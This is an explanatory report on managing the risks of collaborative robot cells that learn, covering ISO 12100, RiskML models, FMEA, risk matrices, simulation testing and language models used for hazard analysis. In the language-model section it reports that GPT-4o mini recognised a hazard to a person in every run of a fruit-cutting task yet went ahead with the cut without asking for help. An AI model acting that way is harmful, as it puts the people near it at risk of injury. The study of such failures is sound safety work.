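# Risk management for AI systems that work alongside people

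## What are collaborative AI systems, and what does it mean to manage their risk?

A collaborative AI system works with people towards a common goal and relies partly on machine learning. In most cases so far, the people and the machine share a physical space, such as a bench where a worker and a robot arm handle the same parts. Managing the risk of such a system means finding out which harmful events its errors could cause, how likely and how severe those events are, and which measures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level without giving up the benefits of learning. Engineers have long done most of this for ordinary machines, but their methods rely on a written description of how the machine behaves, which trained components lack.

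Collaboration is a property of the work rather than the robot. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* covers the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots. It reports that the standards committee advises against the word "cobot" because any robot can be used in a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment. The same arm can therefore be harmless in one task and dangerous in another, depending on the tool it holds and where the worker's hands go.

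### A robot arm that learns to sort

Much of the research on this subject uses CORAL, a small sorting cell built by Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano. In the cell, a robot arm and a worker move coloured objects from a conveyor belt into boxes. A camera above the belt photographs each object. Software separates the object from the background and computes its colour histogram, a tally of how much of each colour the image contains. A classifier turns the histogram into three probabilities, one for each box, and the arm puts the object in the box with the highest probability.

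The classifier starts with no knowledge of the task and learns it from the worker. A second sensor, which measures depth, tracks the worker's body movements. When the worker puts an object in a box, the cell treats that box as the correct answer and adjusts the classifier on that one example. The worker can also correct the arm with a gesture, as *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (2021) describes in an early account of the cell.

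Whether the arm acts alone depends on a threshold K. Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the formula

K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1),

where n is the number of boxes. For three boxes this comes to 0.333 + 0.05, or about 0.38. If the highest probability reaches K, the arm sorts the object. Otherwise the cell prompts the worker to do it and learns from the result. The first term is the probability that pure guessing would give each box, and the second is a small margin against near-ties. It is a low bar. A classifier that gives 0.40 to the red box and 0.30 to each of the others clears it, although by its own estimate the object probably belongs somewhere else. In an earlier experiment, Rimawi and Todescato (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, tried 0.33, which produced near-ties, and 0.50, which took too long to train, and settled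 on 0.40. They chose the value to get the sorting done, and safety did not enter into it.

Learning is attractive because it makes these systems flexible. A conventional robot usually needs new code for a new product. Fraunhofer Italia's *CORAL* page describes a system that learns a new task by imitation, so the person who knows the job can teach it without a programmer. Learning also helps with perception that is hard to program by hand. Every object, position and shadow changes the image a little, and the classifier learns to handle those variations from examples. A few hand-written rules would probably be enough to recognize red, green and blue cubes, but they would not be enough for bruised fruit or crumpled packaging.

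### Why the errors of a learned component are hard to foresee

Suppose an engineer had written a sorting rule by hand that used the first box whenever the red value exceeded some number. That rule would also fail in poor light, but the engineer could work out from it how dark it has to be, and the rule would fail at that point every time. A trained classifier learns the boundary between one box and the next from examples, and in CORAL that boundary moves with each demonstration. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) calls such components stochastic rather than deterministic. In practice, an engineer can measure how often the classifier errs on a set of test images but cannot list in advance the situations in which it will err.

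The experiment by Rimawi and Todescato illustrates the difficulty. They let the arm learn until it worked mostly alone, then switched off the lights for the camera. The share of the most recent five objects that the arm had sorted by itself fell to zero. The worker had to sort 44 of the 82 objects in the dark phase, but the arm had recovered by the end of it. When the researchers turned the lights back on, performance fell again, because the cell had adapted to the dark and the original lighting had become unfamiliar. Inspecting the classifier on the first day could not have revealed this second failure, because the training that caused it had not yet happened.

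This was a single laboratory cell, and the measure was how often the arm worked alone, not how often it was right or how close it came to anyone. *CAIS-DMA* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software that helps the cell recover, leaves safety to future work. Prompting the worker is the mild outcome. According to *GResilience* (2023), lost lighting or a second person in the camera's view can make the arm drop objects or put them in the wrong box. The threshold offers no protection when the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

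### Hazard, harm and risk

Adigun and colleagues describe the danger that a poor classification sends the arm somewhere the worker does not expect, and the arm hits the worker. A cube in the wrong box would not itself injure anyone. Safety engineers have separate terms for the parts of such an accident, usually taken from ISO 12100, the basic standard for designing safe machines. Its current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010).

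| Term | Meaning | In the sorting cell |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to health | A bruised or crushed hand |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving arm |
| Hazardous situation | A person's exposure to at least one hazard | The worker reaches towards the boxes while the arm can move |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The arm swings to the wrong box, across the worker's hand |
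| Risk | The likelihood of harm combined with its severity | How probable such a blow is, taken together with how badly it would injure |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after protective measures | A light knock that the safeguards still allow |

Likelihood and severity can change separately. Padding on the gripper reduces only the severity of a blow, while a wider gap between the boxes and the worker's usual position reduces only its likelihood.

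ISO also defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management for organisations. *Risk, Hazard and Harm*, a guide for people who work in quality management, compares the two definitions. A failed lamp that only makes the arm wait for the worker poses no risk in the machine-safety sense, because nobody gets hurt, but it does in the ISO 31000 sense, because it affects the objective of sorting without help. Rimawi assessed the cell in this second sense, rating ten components, from the lights to the human, by how critical their confidentiality, integrity and availability are, with no category for injury. The availability of the lights ranks as high as that of the robot.

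Uncertainty can also have a favourable effect on objectives. For example, the arm may pick up a new product faster than planned, which benefits the firm. Some gains may even be in safety. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from the German occupational-safety institute IFA, points out that AI makes new types of protective devices and assistance systems possible. The broader definition therefore includes the reasons for using learning at all, which a definition limited to harm leaves out. But it also lets somebody offset a worker's injury against faster sorting. In machine-safety practice, designers guard against that trade by ranking safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then usability, then cost. Robot-safety engineers nearly always use "risk" in the harm-based sense.

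### One hazard through the ISO 12100 cycle

ISO 12100 is mainly a procedure. A draft of its next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), lists five steps: set the limits of the machine, identify hazards, estimate the risk, evaluate it, and reduce it. Designers repeat these steps until the risk is low enough. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) records that a further draft went to ballot in July 2026, with the definitions of harm, hazard and risk unchanged. The moving arm in the sorting cell can illustrate these steps.

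The limits of the machine cover what it is for, who uses it, in what space, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. For the cell, they would include coloured cubes, a trained worker, a lit belt, and the likelihood that the worker will occasionally reach in to retrieve a misplaced cube. In the draft, ISO adds limits on the use of AI and gives the type of training data as an example. If the classifier has been trained only under lamplight, the designer should record that as a limit. ISO's earlier guidance on machine learning in machinery, *Safety of machinery* (2021), deals with applications "designed to act within specific limits". A cell that keeps learning during operation will stay within its limits only if someone enforces them.

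The next step is identification. The hazard is the arm, the hazardous event is a swing to the wrong box, and the designer looks for everything that could cause it. The draft's list of reasons for malfunction now includes "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence", alongside familiar reasons such as software errors and disturbances in the power supply.

To estimate severity, the designer must consider the worst harm that can realistically occur, even if it is improbable. In this case, it might be a hand trapped between the gripper and the edge of a box. The likelihood of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm. A worker can more easily dodge a robot arm that moves slowly along a familiar path than one that moves in an unexpected direction.

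In a cell that learns, exposure and errors are not independent. When the lamp fails, wrong classifications become more likely, and the worker has to reach in far more often to respond to the cell's requests for help. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lamp is out 1 per cent of the time. In good light, the classifier errs on 1 per cent of objects, and the worker's hands are within reach of the arm for 5 per cent of them. In the dark, those figures rise to 20 and 50 per cent. An assessor who multiplies the overall error rate (1.19 per cent) by the overall exposure (5.45 per cent) concludes that an error coincides with a hand in reach for about 0.065 per cent of objects. Calculating light and dark separately and adding the results gives about 0.15 per cent, more than twice as much, and two thirds of that comes from the 1 per cent of the time when the lamp is out.

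Such figures are often unavailable. ISO accepts in the draft that only a qualitative estimate is possible in many applications, and it warns designers not to assume that the risk is low because there have been no accidents. That warning is useful for a new type of cell, which has hardly any accident history.

Evaluation means deciding whether the risk needs to be reduced. The draft ties tolerable risk to what society currently accepts in a given context, so this step requires judgement as well as measurement, though the judgement is easy when the risk is a trapped hand.

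Reduction follows a fixed order. Designers first change the machine itself, for instance by making the arm lighter or slower. They then add safeguards, and only after that do they turn to instructions and warnings, which may not stand in for the first two. For robots near people, there are three main modes of safe collaboration:

- In a monitored stop, the robot stands still for as long as a person is in the shared space.
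- In separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that a protective distance to the person remains.
- In force limiting, contact may happen, but restrictions on the robot's speed, mass or power keep it below the limits for pain or injury.

None of these depends on the classifier identifying a cube's colour correctly, which is a major advantage when the classifier's reliability is in doubt. The cell in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* uses separation monitoring.

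The designer then repeats the process, because a safeguard can create new problems. Separation monitoring halts the arm whenever the worker comes close, but this cell needs the worker to come close in order to learn, so sorting slows down. ISO's draft lists slower production as an incentive to defeat a safeguard, so the designer has to consider whether somebody will be tempted to switch the monitor off. The designer also has to consider how the monitor detects the worker. If it relied on the same depth sensor that captures the demonstrations, one faulty sensor could both corrupt the training and disable the protection.

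### The case for starting from risk

Adigun and colleagues argue that a risk perspective is the key to controlling undesired events while still realising the opportunities that learning offers. Engineers usually assure a machine by specifying correct behaviour and then showing that the machine conforms. This approach falls short for a system that learns, because nobody can write a complete specification of which images count as a red cube, and no classifier will be right on all of them. Insisting on freedom from error would therefore mean giving up learning, whereas asking which errors can hurt somebody lets engineers tolerate the harmless ones. A misplaced cube while the worker stands three metres away delays the work by a few seconds, so engineers can concentrate on errors that happen when a hand is in reach.

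The idea took shape over about a year. Early in 2021, most of the same researchers set out a programme with three strands: automated handling of compliance requirements, risk management, and assurance methods guided by risk. In March, *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* offered a first risk model for such systems and left its real-world application to later work. By December, when the thesis paper appeared as a preprint, risk had become the organising idea for the whole assurance process. Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2022) published the peer-reviewed version in the magazine *Computer*, and their abstract describes their "vision of and progress toward" such a process. They had a laboratory demonstrator and a simulation but no field trial. The work therefore gives reasons to expect the approach to help, but does not show that it has prevented injuries.

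The thesis also assumes that somebody has identified the dangerous errors and has a usable estimate of how likely they are, because effort can't be directed at them otherwise. The lighting experiment raises some doubt about this assumption. A hazard missing from the list gets no estimate and no safeguard, and in a cell that keeps learning, the list can go out of date from one shift to the next.

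## How are the risks of a learned component identified and written down?

A camera, a neural network and a robot arm can all work as built and still injure somebody after the light changes. Engineers usually look for hazards by asking which part could break, which isn't enough for a learned component. Adigun and colleagues therefore trace harm back to the surroundings. They use a simulated sorting cell in which a network finds the moving objects and the worker's hands in a camera image, and a controller brakes the arm when a hand comes too close. An accident in such a cell would develop in five steps, and engineers can interrupt it at any of them.

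| Step | Example | Possible interruption |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings change | A lamp fails | A backup lamp, or a light sensor that halts the arm |
| The component misperceives | The network misses the worker's left hand | Retraining on dark images |
| The controller acts on the error | The arm keeps its speed | A rule that slows the arm whenever detection is uncertain |
| The distance limit is broken | The hand is inside the protective distance | A laser scanner that stops the arm without using the network |
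| Contact follows | The gripper strikes the hand | Low speed, low mass, padding |

The scanner is useful here only if it is independent of the network. In the simulated cell, the network feeds the same controller that is supposed to keep the distance, so if the network misses a hand, both detection and distance-keeping fail.

A single change can also affect the chain at several points. In one simulation, the conveyor belt sped up from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The arm sped up as well, which enlarged the protective distance around it. The arm and the objects were no longer synchronised, and the last object fell off the end of the belt. Meanwhile, the worker's left hand was very close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera. An engineer who had considered belt speed only as a cause of blurred images would have missed most of this.

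### The elements of a RiskML model

To write such chains down, *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* extends RiskML, a modelling language from earlier work on the risks of choosing open-source software components. A RiskML model is a diagram of boxes and arrows. The extension adds domain features, which are measurable properties of the surroundings that affect the learned component.

| Element | Meaning | In the sorting cell |
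|---|---|---|
| Actor | Somebody with a stake in the outcome | The worker, or the firm that runs the cell |
| Goal | Something an actor wants to obtain or keep | Contact does not happen |
| Situation | Circumstances in which a risk exists | Close interaction |
| Indicator | A characteristic of the situation | Human and robot are in the shared space |
| Event | A change in circumstances that affects a goal | Insufficient distance |
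| Condition | A measurable test of whether the event has occurred | The distance is less than *x* |
| Likelihood | How probable the event is | The estimated chance that the distance falls below *x* |
| Impact | The effect of the event on a goal | Contact becomes possible |
| Domain feature | A measurable property of the surroundings that affects the learned component | Light level |

The arrows connect these elements. An actor wants a goal, a situation exposes the system to an event, and the event has an impact on the goal. Events can also be welcome, such as Adigun and colleagues' example of a successful stop before a collision.

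The notation handles severity less well. The first version of the method lets the modeller specify an event's impact, and treats the impact as high if none is specified. This default is cautious, but it rates a brushed sleeve the same as a crushed hand. A designer who follows ISO 12100 would still need to estimate the worst realistic injury separately.

### A small model of the sorting cell

The published model has two branches. One starts from the situation "close interaction", whose indicator is that the human and robot are in the shared space. The modeller attaches the light level, a human speed between 0 and 2 metres per second, and a robot speed between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. This situation exposes the cell to the event "insufficient distance", which occurs when the human and robot are less than *x* apart. The value of *x* varies because the protective zone grows when the robot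 moves faster. The event damages the goal "contact does not happen", and through it the broader goals of successful collaboration and trust.

These ranges determine which situations are tested. If a worker and an arm move straight towards each other at the top speeds in their ranges, the gap closes at 4 metres per second, or 40 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Tests that stay within the ranges leave out an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second, which is below its range but could still trap a hand against a box. They also leave out a worker who snatches at a falling cube faster than 2 metres per second.

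The other branch starts from "online training", the period in which the classifier learns from the worker. This period exposes the cell to the event "poor AI quality", which damages the goal "accurate learning" and then the general goal that the system respects human needs. The modeller has to find a suitable condition. The share of objects that the arm sorts without help would be a poor choice, because it would count confident mistakes as successes. A better condition might be that the arm has put more than five of the last fifty objects in the wrong box. Both numbers are invented for this example, and someone would have to justify them.

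The model links these two events to different goals, but in the cell they are connected, because a wrong classification can send the arm towards the worker's hand. An engineer who uses the model for safety should add an arrow from "poor AI quality" to "insufficient distance". Without that arrow, the training branch appears to affect only product quality.

### Why illuminance is more useful than pixels

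A network receives a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels as 921,600 numbers, and almost every possible combination of these numbers is noise. Researchers can fool a network by changing a few of them, but Adigun and colleagues object that the resulting images are often unrealistic or invalid, so it is hard to conclude anything about a real workplace from them. If the tester instead sets the illuminance to 150 lux, the belt speed to 0.3 metres per second and the worker's hand to a position above the belt, the simulator can render an image that a real camera might produce.

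Domain features also help engineers find repairs. After many simulated runs, the method labels each combination of features as compliant or non-compliant and fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the two groups. In the published example, non-compliance is very likely when illuminance is below 100 lux. The remedy is to light the workspace properly, which engineers could not have worked out from a list of dangerous pixel values. For failures in better light, they can generate more images of the combinations that cause trouble and retrain the network on them.

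However, a few features cannot capture everything that matters in an image. Diffuse daylight and a glaring lamp can give the same lux reading but cast very different shadows. In a cell that keeps learning, the effect of a feature also depends on what happened before. In Rimawi and Todescato's experiment, normal lighting became a problem once the classifier had adapted to the dark. A 100-lux minimum would not have detected this problem. The modeller would have needed a feature such as the time since the lighting last changed.

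Once the risk model exists, the engineers turn each situation in it into a claim to test. For the sorting cell, the claim would be that the risk of insufficient distance during close interaction is acceptable across the stated ranges of light and speed. If such a claim holds for every event that threatens the goal, the engineers may conclude that contact will not happen, or at least that the remaining risk is acceptable. The claims and their evidence form part of an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. To collect evidence, Adigun and colleagues run the whole cell in a simulator, search the ranges for violations of the condition, and feed the estimated likelihoods back into the risk model.

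### Checklists, failure tables and fault injection

Most industrial practice is simpler. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) describes hazard analysis as mainly human reasoning and past experience, supported by checklists and spreadsheets. A machinery checklist typically names forms of harm such as crushing, shearing, cutting and entanglement. It takes little effort to use and stops people from forgetting hazards that the industry already knows. But somebody still has to work out which gloves, shadows or belt speeds would cause a particular network to fail to detect a hand.

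In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a machine part by part and write down how each part could fail, what might cause the failure, and what would happen next. They can include a neural network if they treat a wrong output as a failure even when nothing has broken. For example, one row might list a missed hand as the failure, dim light or a dark glove as the cause, and the arm not braking as the effect. Such a row is close to a RiskML chain in table form.

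An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss combinations like the one in the belt example, which involved a faster arm, a timing mismatch and a hidden hand. In a common version of the method, engineers also rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. A rare crushing injury might then score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, the same as a frequent light bruise at 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. Multiplying the ratings has no basis because they only express an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse.

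Fault injection replaces part of this guesswork with an experiment in which engineers deliberately introduce an error and watch what happens. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm that drilled or welded a workpiece near two human hands. In each run they corrupted the readings of one joint sensor and recorded a violation whenever the tool came within 0.2 metres of a hand. They ran 100 trials for each task, half with a bias that shifted the reading and half with random noise.

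The biased readings often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly. They led to 1,402 recorded samples in violation during welding and 1,092 during drilling. The noisy readings led to none. The path-planning software usually could not produce a plan until the noise stopped, so the arm waited or skipped a step. An FMEA that recorded both faults as "sensor gives wrong position" would have missed this difference. However, a hundred noisy runs without a violation cannot rule out a true violation rate of 2 or 3 per cent, and the simulated hands stayed in fixed positions.

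The same technique would work on a learned component. An engineer could delete the worker's hand from the network's output for half a second and see whether the arm still stops. That would test the later part of the chain, from misperception to contact, but it would not show how often the network misses a hand or in what light. Domain features address that earlier part, so the two techniques complement each other.

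### How far assessors disagree

After listing the hazards, engineers normally rate each one for severity and likelihood and look up the result in a risk matrix. In a typical three-by-three matrix, an "unlikely" event is a moderate risk if it is "harmful" and an intolerable risk if it is "extremely harmful". Dozens of these tools exist, and they give different results for the same hazard.

*Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah, 2012) applied 31 tools to the same 20 hazardous situations. Sixteen of the situations received the lowest possible rating from at least one tool and the highest possible rating from another. On a common scale, the tools' average ratings ranged from 37.5 to 91.7 per cent. Some of this spread comes from crude scales, since a tool with only two or three risk levels will often give its lowest or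 highest rating. Crude scales are also a problem in themselves. One tool had only two levels of severity and put the loss of a fingertip in the same level as death.

People also disagree when they use the same tool. Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, asked 25 practitioners to rate four detailed scenarios on several scales. On average, 83 per cent of them chose the most popular level for severity, but only 49 per cent did so for the probability of harm. In one scenario, a control fault starts a robot while a worker has his back to it, changing a tool on a lathe. Depending on the scale, agreement ranged from 74 to 100 per cent on severity and from 33 to 54 per cent on probability, although everybody had read the same description of the fault, the robot's speed and the worker's exposure.

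Scales with more levels produce less agreement, and the probability scales tended to have more levels, but this does not explain the whole gap. Average agreement was about 52 per cent on the one probability scale with three levels, against 86 and 89 per cent on the two severity scales with three levels. Better wording did not help either, since a probability scale with none of the design flaws under study produced only 46 per cent agreement. IRSST's *Machine Safety*, a summary of the research programme from the Quebec occupational-safety institute that funded it, reports the same weakness for the likelihood of the hazardous event, which is where a classifier's errors would enter the assessment.

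More time to think may not make people's risk ratings agree. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of public leisure activities and travel, and found that the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt traced this variation to differences in beliefs and worldviews. Machine-safety engineers share more training than people who rate leisure activities, so the result is at most suggestive for them.

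### Cox's objection to risk matrices

Even if assessors agreed perfectly, a risk matrix could still rank hazards wrongly for mathematical reasons. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one. When severe events are rarer than mild ones, the ratings can be worse than random.

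A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Let severity and likelihood each run from 0 to 1, let risk be their product, and divide both axes at 0.5. A hazard in the lower half of both is rated low, and a hazard in the upper half of only one is rated medium. Suppose severity and likelihood add up to 0.75 for every hazard, so more severe hazards are less likely. A hazard with severity 0.40 and likelihood 0.35 is rated low, and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Every medium hazard here has a smaller risk than every low one, with 0.125 as the dividing value.

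Robot cells probably resemble this case, since light knocks are frequent and crushing injuries are rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that such mixtures are quite common.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends abandoning matrices for fully quantitative methods. Cox instead asks users to be cautious and to explain the judgements behind their ratings. Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues defend the scales because numerical data are often unavailable in machine safety, and a simple scale at least makes people assess each situation systematically. A machine designer also mostly has to decide whether each hazard needs a safeguard, and can do that without ranking every pair of hazards correctly. But this defence is weaker when practitioners cannot agree on likelihood, because the decision often depends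 on it.

Using RiskML with simulation should reduce disagreement between engineers, but not eliminate it. They can hardly disagree about whether a simulated distance fell below *x*, and they get the likelihood by counting runs instead of choosing between "possible" and "probable". They can still disagree about how often the cell is dark or how fast people reach, but these questions are narrower and some are easy to settle. For example, a light meter left in the workshop for a month would show how often the cell is dark. It is reasonable to expect better agreement, but neither of the two RiskML papers tests whether different modellers would produce similar models of the same cell.

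### Factors that the modeller leaves out

The main weakness of the approach is that factors missing from the model go unexamined. Suppose that dark gloves make the network miss hands, but the modeller has included only light and speed. If every simulated worker has bare hands, the simulation will produce no glove-related violations, and the decision tree cannot split on a feature it does not have, so the report will show no sign of the problem. Real test data would reveal more, because the same light and speed would sometimes lead to different outcomes, which suggests that a factor is missing.

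Huck and colleagues measured a version of this problem. They deliberately built safety flaws into two human-robot workplaces and described each workplace as a simple network of states and events. They used these networks to derive every sequence of actions that could lead to a collision, then replayed the sequences in a detailed simulator. They also searched the simulator directly to see what the networks had missed.

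In the simpler workplace, the two analyses agreed on 22 dangerous sequences and the simple model missed one. In the more complex workplace, they agreed on 44, but the simple model missed 11 and raised 39 false alarms. In some of the missed sequences, a worker bent over the workpiece accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot struck the worker's head. The simple model missed these because it did not represent accidental button presses in enough detail.

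Leaving such things out meant missing about one dangerous sequence in five. The combined method still found significantly more dangerous sequences than simulation alone for the same number of runs, so the simple model was worth having. Huck and colleagues suggest using part of the computing budget for a search that does not depend on the simple model. They also point out that a simulator leaves out parts of the real workplace too. The count of 11 therefore excludes anything missing from both the simple model and the simulator, such as a worker's loose sleeve.

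### Can language models find the missing hazards?

A language model has been trained on far more accident reports and safety manuals than any engineer could read, so it might suggest factors that a design team has overlooked. Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. The largest, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the car industry. It compiled 3,000 hazard analyses by certified engineers, all about unintended acceleration, and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them.

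Given a few worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the causal chain from the malfunction to the hazardous event. The models tended to omit the context. In one case, the engineers had described a downhill road and a vehicle 33 metres ahead, and the model wrote about a straight road and a rear-end collision. It left out the slope and the distance, which a RiskML modeller would record as domain features.

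The models were also poor at rating the risk. The best score for assigning the standard's risk classes was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.171 for a handful of hand-written rules. More worryingly, the models placed 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated as safety-relevant in the class that needs no special safety measures. This figure rose to 41.0 per cent when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Two human reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the ratings, though they had gone through a calibration phase and were checking existing answers. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including GPT-5.5, so the exact figures will date quickly.

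Results also depend on which vendor's model an engineer uses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied systems-theoretic analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions, with models from five vendors, and thoroughness varied more than threefold. In one analysis, all 156 possible unsafe actions had a linked hazard and a safety constraint. The software guaranteed this by creating a slot for each action and deriving a constraint from it, so full coverage is no evidence that the list of 15 hazards was complete.

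Models that work from images can do better on visible hazards. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, found 18 of 19 hazards in a staged scenario. It missed a gas cylinder hidden behind another object and raised four false alarms, two of them about things that were not there. It was much less reliable in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), where it predicted a fire in 88 of 100 runs of a scene without any hazard. Finding a hazard also did not guarantee a safe response. In all 100 runs of a fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o mini recognised a hazard to a person but went ahead with the cut without asking for help.

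The most relevant test for collaborative robots is in *WAtcher* (2026), which asked AI judges whether a planned robot movement was dangerous. Some questions showed the same knife cut with a person's hand either in the way or safely to the side. Eight judges caught every dangerous case, but seven of them also flagged at least 86 per cent of the safe ones, because they reacted to the knife and ignored the position of the hand. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged 14 per cent of the safe cases.

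During design, false alarms take an engineer some time to read, which is worthwhile if it uncovers a hazard that would otherwise be overlooked. Misses are harder to handle because models often miss the same things. In the same test, at least eight judges overlooked the same 26 hazards, including six contacts between a mug and a rack, so a majority vote among them would not have helped. Safe-Guard, a separate detector in the test, caught 22 of the 26. A team that wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different kind of method.

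## How does simulation find dangerous situations and estimate their likelihood?

A risk model, whether in RiskML or a similar notation, gives engineers ranges of light, speed and movement to examine and a measurable event to watch for. These ranges contain too many combinations to test with a real arm and a real worker, and some tests would injure the worker, so engineers simulate the whole cell. They find dangerous situations by steering the simulation towards conditions likely to cause the event. Because these runs overrepresent dangerous conditions, their failure rate must be corrected before it can be used as a probability. Otherwise, engineers need a separate set of runs in which conditions occur in realistic proportions.

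### Why tests on stored data miss failures

The easiest way to test a network is to measure its errors on a fixed set of labelled images. In such a test, a wrong answer doesn't change the next image. In closed-loop testing, the network's output moves the machine, and the machine's new position determines the next image.

Most of the evidence on how offline and closed-loop testing differ comes from cars. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, that steer a car from camera images. It used 50 random scenarios generated in a driving simulator. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error on stored images from a scenario stayed below 2.5 degrees. It passed the closed-loop test, in which it steered the simulated car, if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

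| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed on stored images, failed in the closed loop | 22 | 17 |
| Failed on stored images, passed in the closed loop | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every stored image, but in the closed loop the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Small errors added up, each shifting the camera's view a little further from where it should have been. Testing on a stored recording doesn't reveal this drift because the next image always shows the road from the correct position.

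In the table, every scenario with large errors on stored images also failed in the closed loop. If this always holds, engineers can reject a network that does badly on stored images without running a simulation. The follow-up paper *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern. The evidence for this link is much weaker for Autumn than for Chauffeur. Autumn failed 46 of the 50 scenarios in the closed loop, so all 24 of its scenarios with large errors would fall among those failures about 6 per cent of the time even if the two tests were unrelated. For Chauffeur, the corresponding figure is about 0.1 per cent.

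Tests with a real car have since found exceptions in both directions. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), researchers drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars and corrupted its sensor data in up to 72 ways. On recorded images, artificial raindrops caused eight times as much squared steering error as a filter that keeps only fine detail. On the road, the car completed the route with the raindrops at their worst, but with the filter it collided after 96 per cent of the route.

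The same happened with a second driving system, which used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car still finished when lidar points were randomly deleted, which removed about a quarter of the detections in recorded data, whereas it failed at every severity of impulse noise tested, although that noise removed less than 4 per cent. During the drives, the researchers noticed that parked vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared, which an average over a recording does not reveal. They made only 119 drives across all conditions, so chance probably explains some of the mismatches, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

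Better metrics can make tests on stored data somewhat better at predicting how a system will drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker correlation between results on stored data and results in simulated driving than earlier studies had reported. Its own metric, which accounts for the model's uncertainty, improved the correlation by over 13 per cent. A component test can also be too pessimistic. The *MoDitector* (2025) experiments added random noise to the output of single modules in a driving system, and the whole system seldom failed unless the noise was extreme.

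When the conveyor belt ran faster in the simulated sorting cell, the robot arm lost its timing and the worker's hand was partly hidden beside it. A stored test set would not have contained this important image, because it arises only when the belt, the arm and the worker affect one another.

Closed-loop runs can also reveal failures that the network did not cause. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) separately examines cases where a robot arm failed even though the network's prediction was adequate, because these can point to flaws in the control algorithm that retraining the network would not fix.

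### Searching through what a worker might do

In one study of a welding cell, 1,000 simulation runs took about five hours on a laptop, so engineers have to choose their runs carefully. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, treat this choice as a search through everything a worker might do.

Their example has a worker, a robot arm and a driverless vehicle. The worker fetches a part from a storage station, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks to the robot and puts the part down. The robot then processes the part and loads it onto the vehicle. The researchers describe the worker's behaviour as a sequence of six actions, each of which can be walking to the other station, picking up, waiting or putting down. This gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. They also vary the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates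 of the spot where the worker puts the part. With only five values for each of these three parameters, every sequence has 5³ = 125 versions, which makes 512,000 behaviours for a very simple job. Simulating them all at the laptop's pace would take more than three months.

The first way to reduce the number of simulations is to exclude impossible sequences of actions. For example, a worker can't put down a part without having picked it up. A small diagram of states and permitted actions is enough to rule out such sequences before any simulation starts, leaving 266 of the 4,096. With 125 versions of each, there are still 33,250 behaviours to simulate, which would take about a week of computing.

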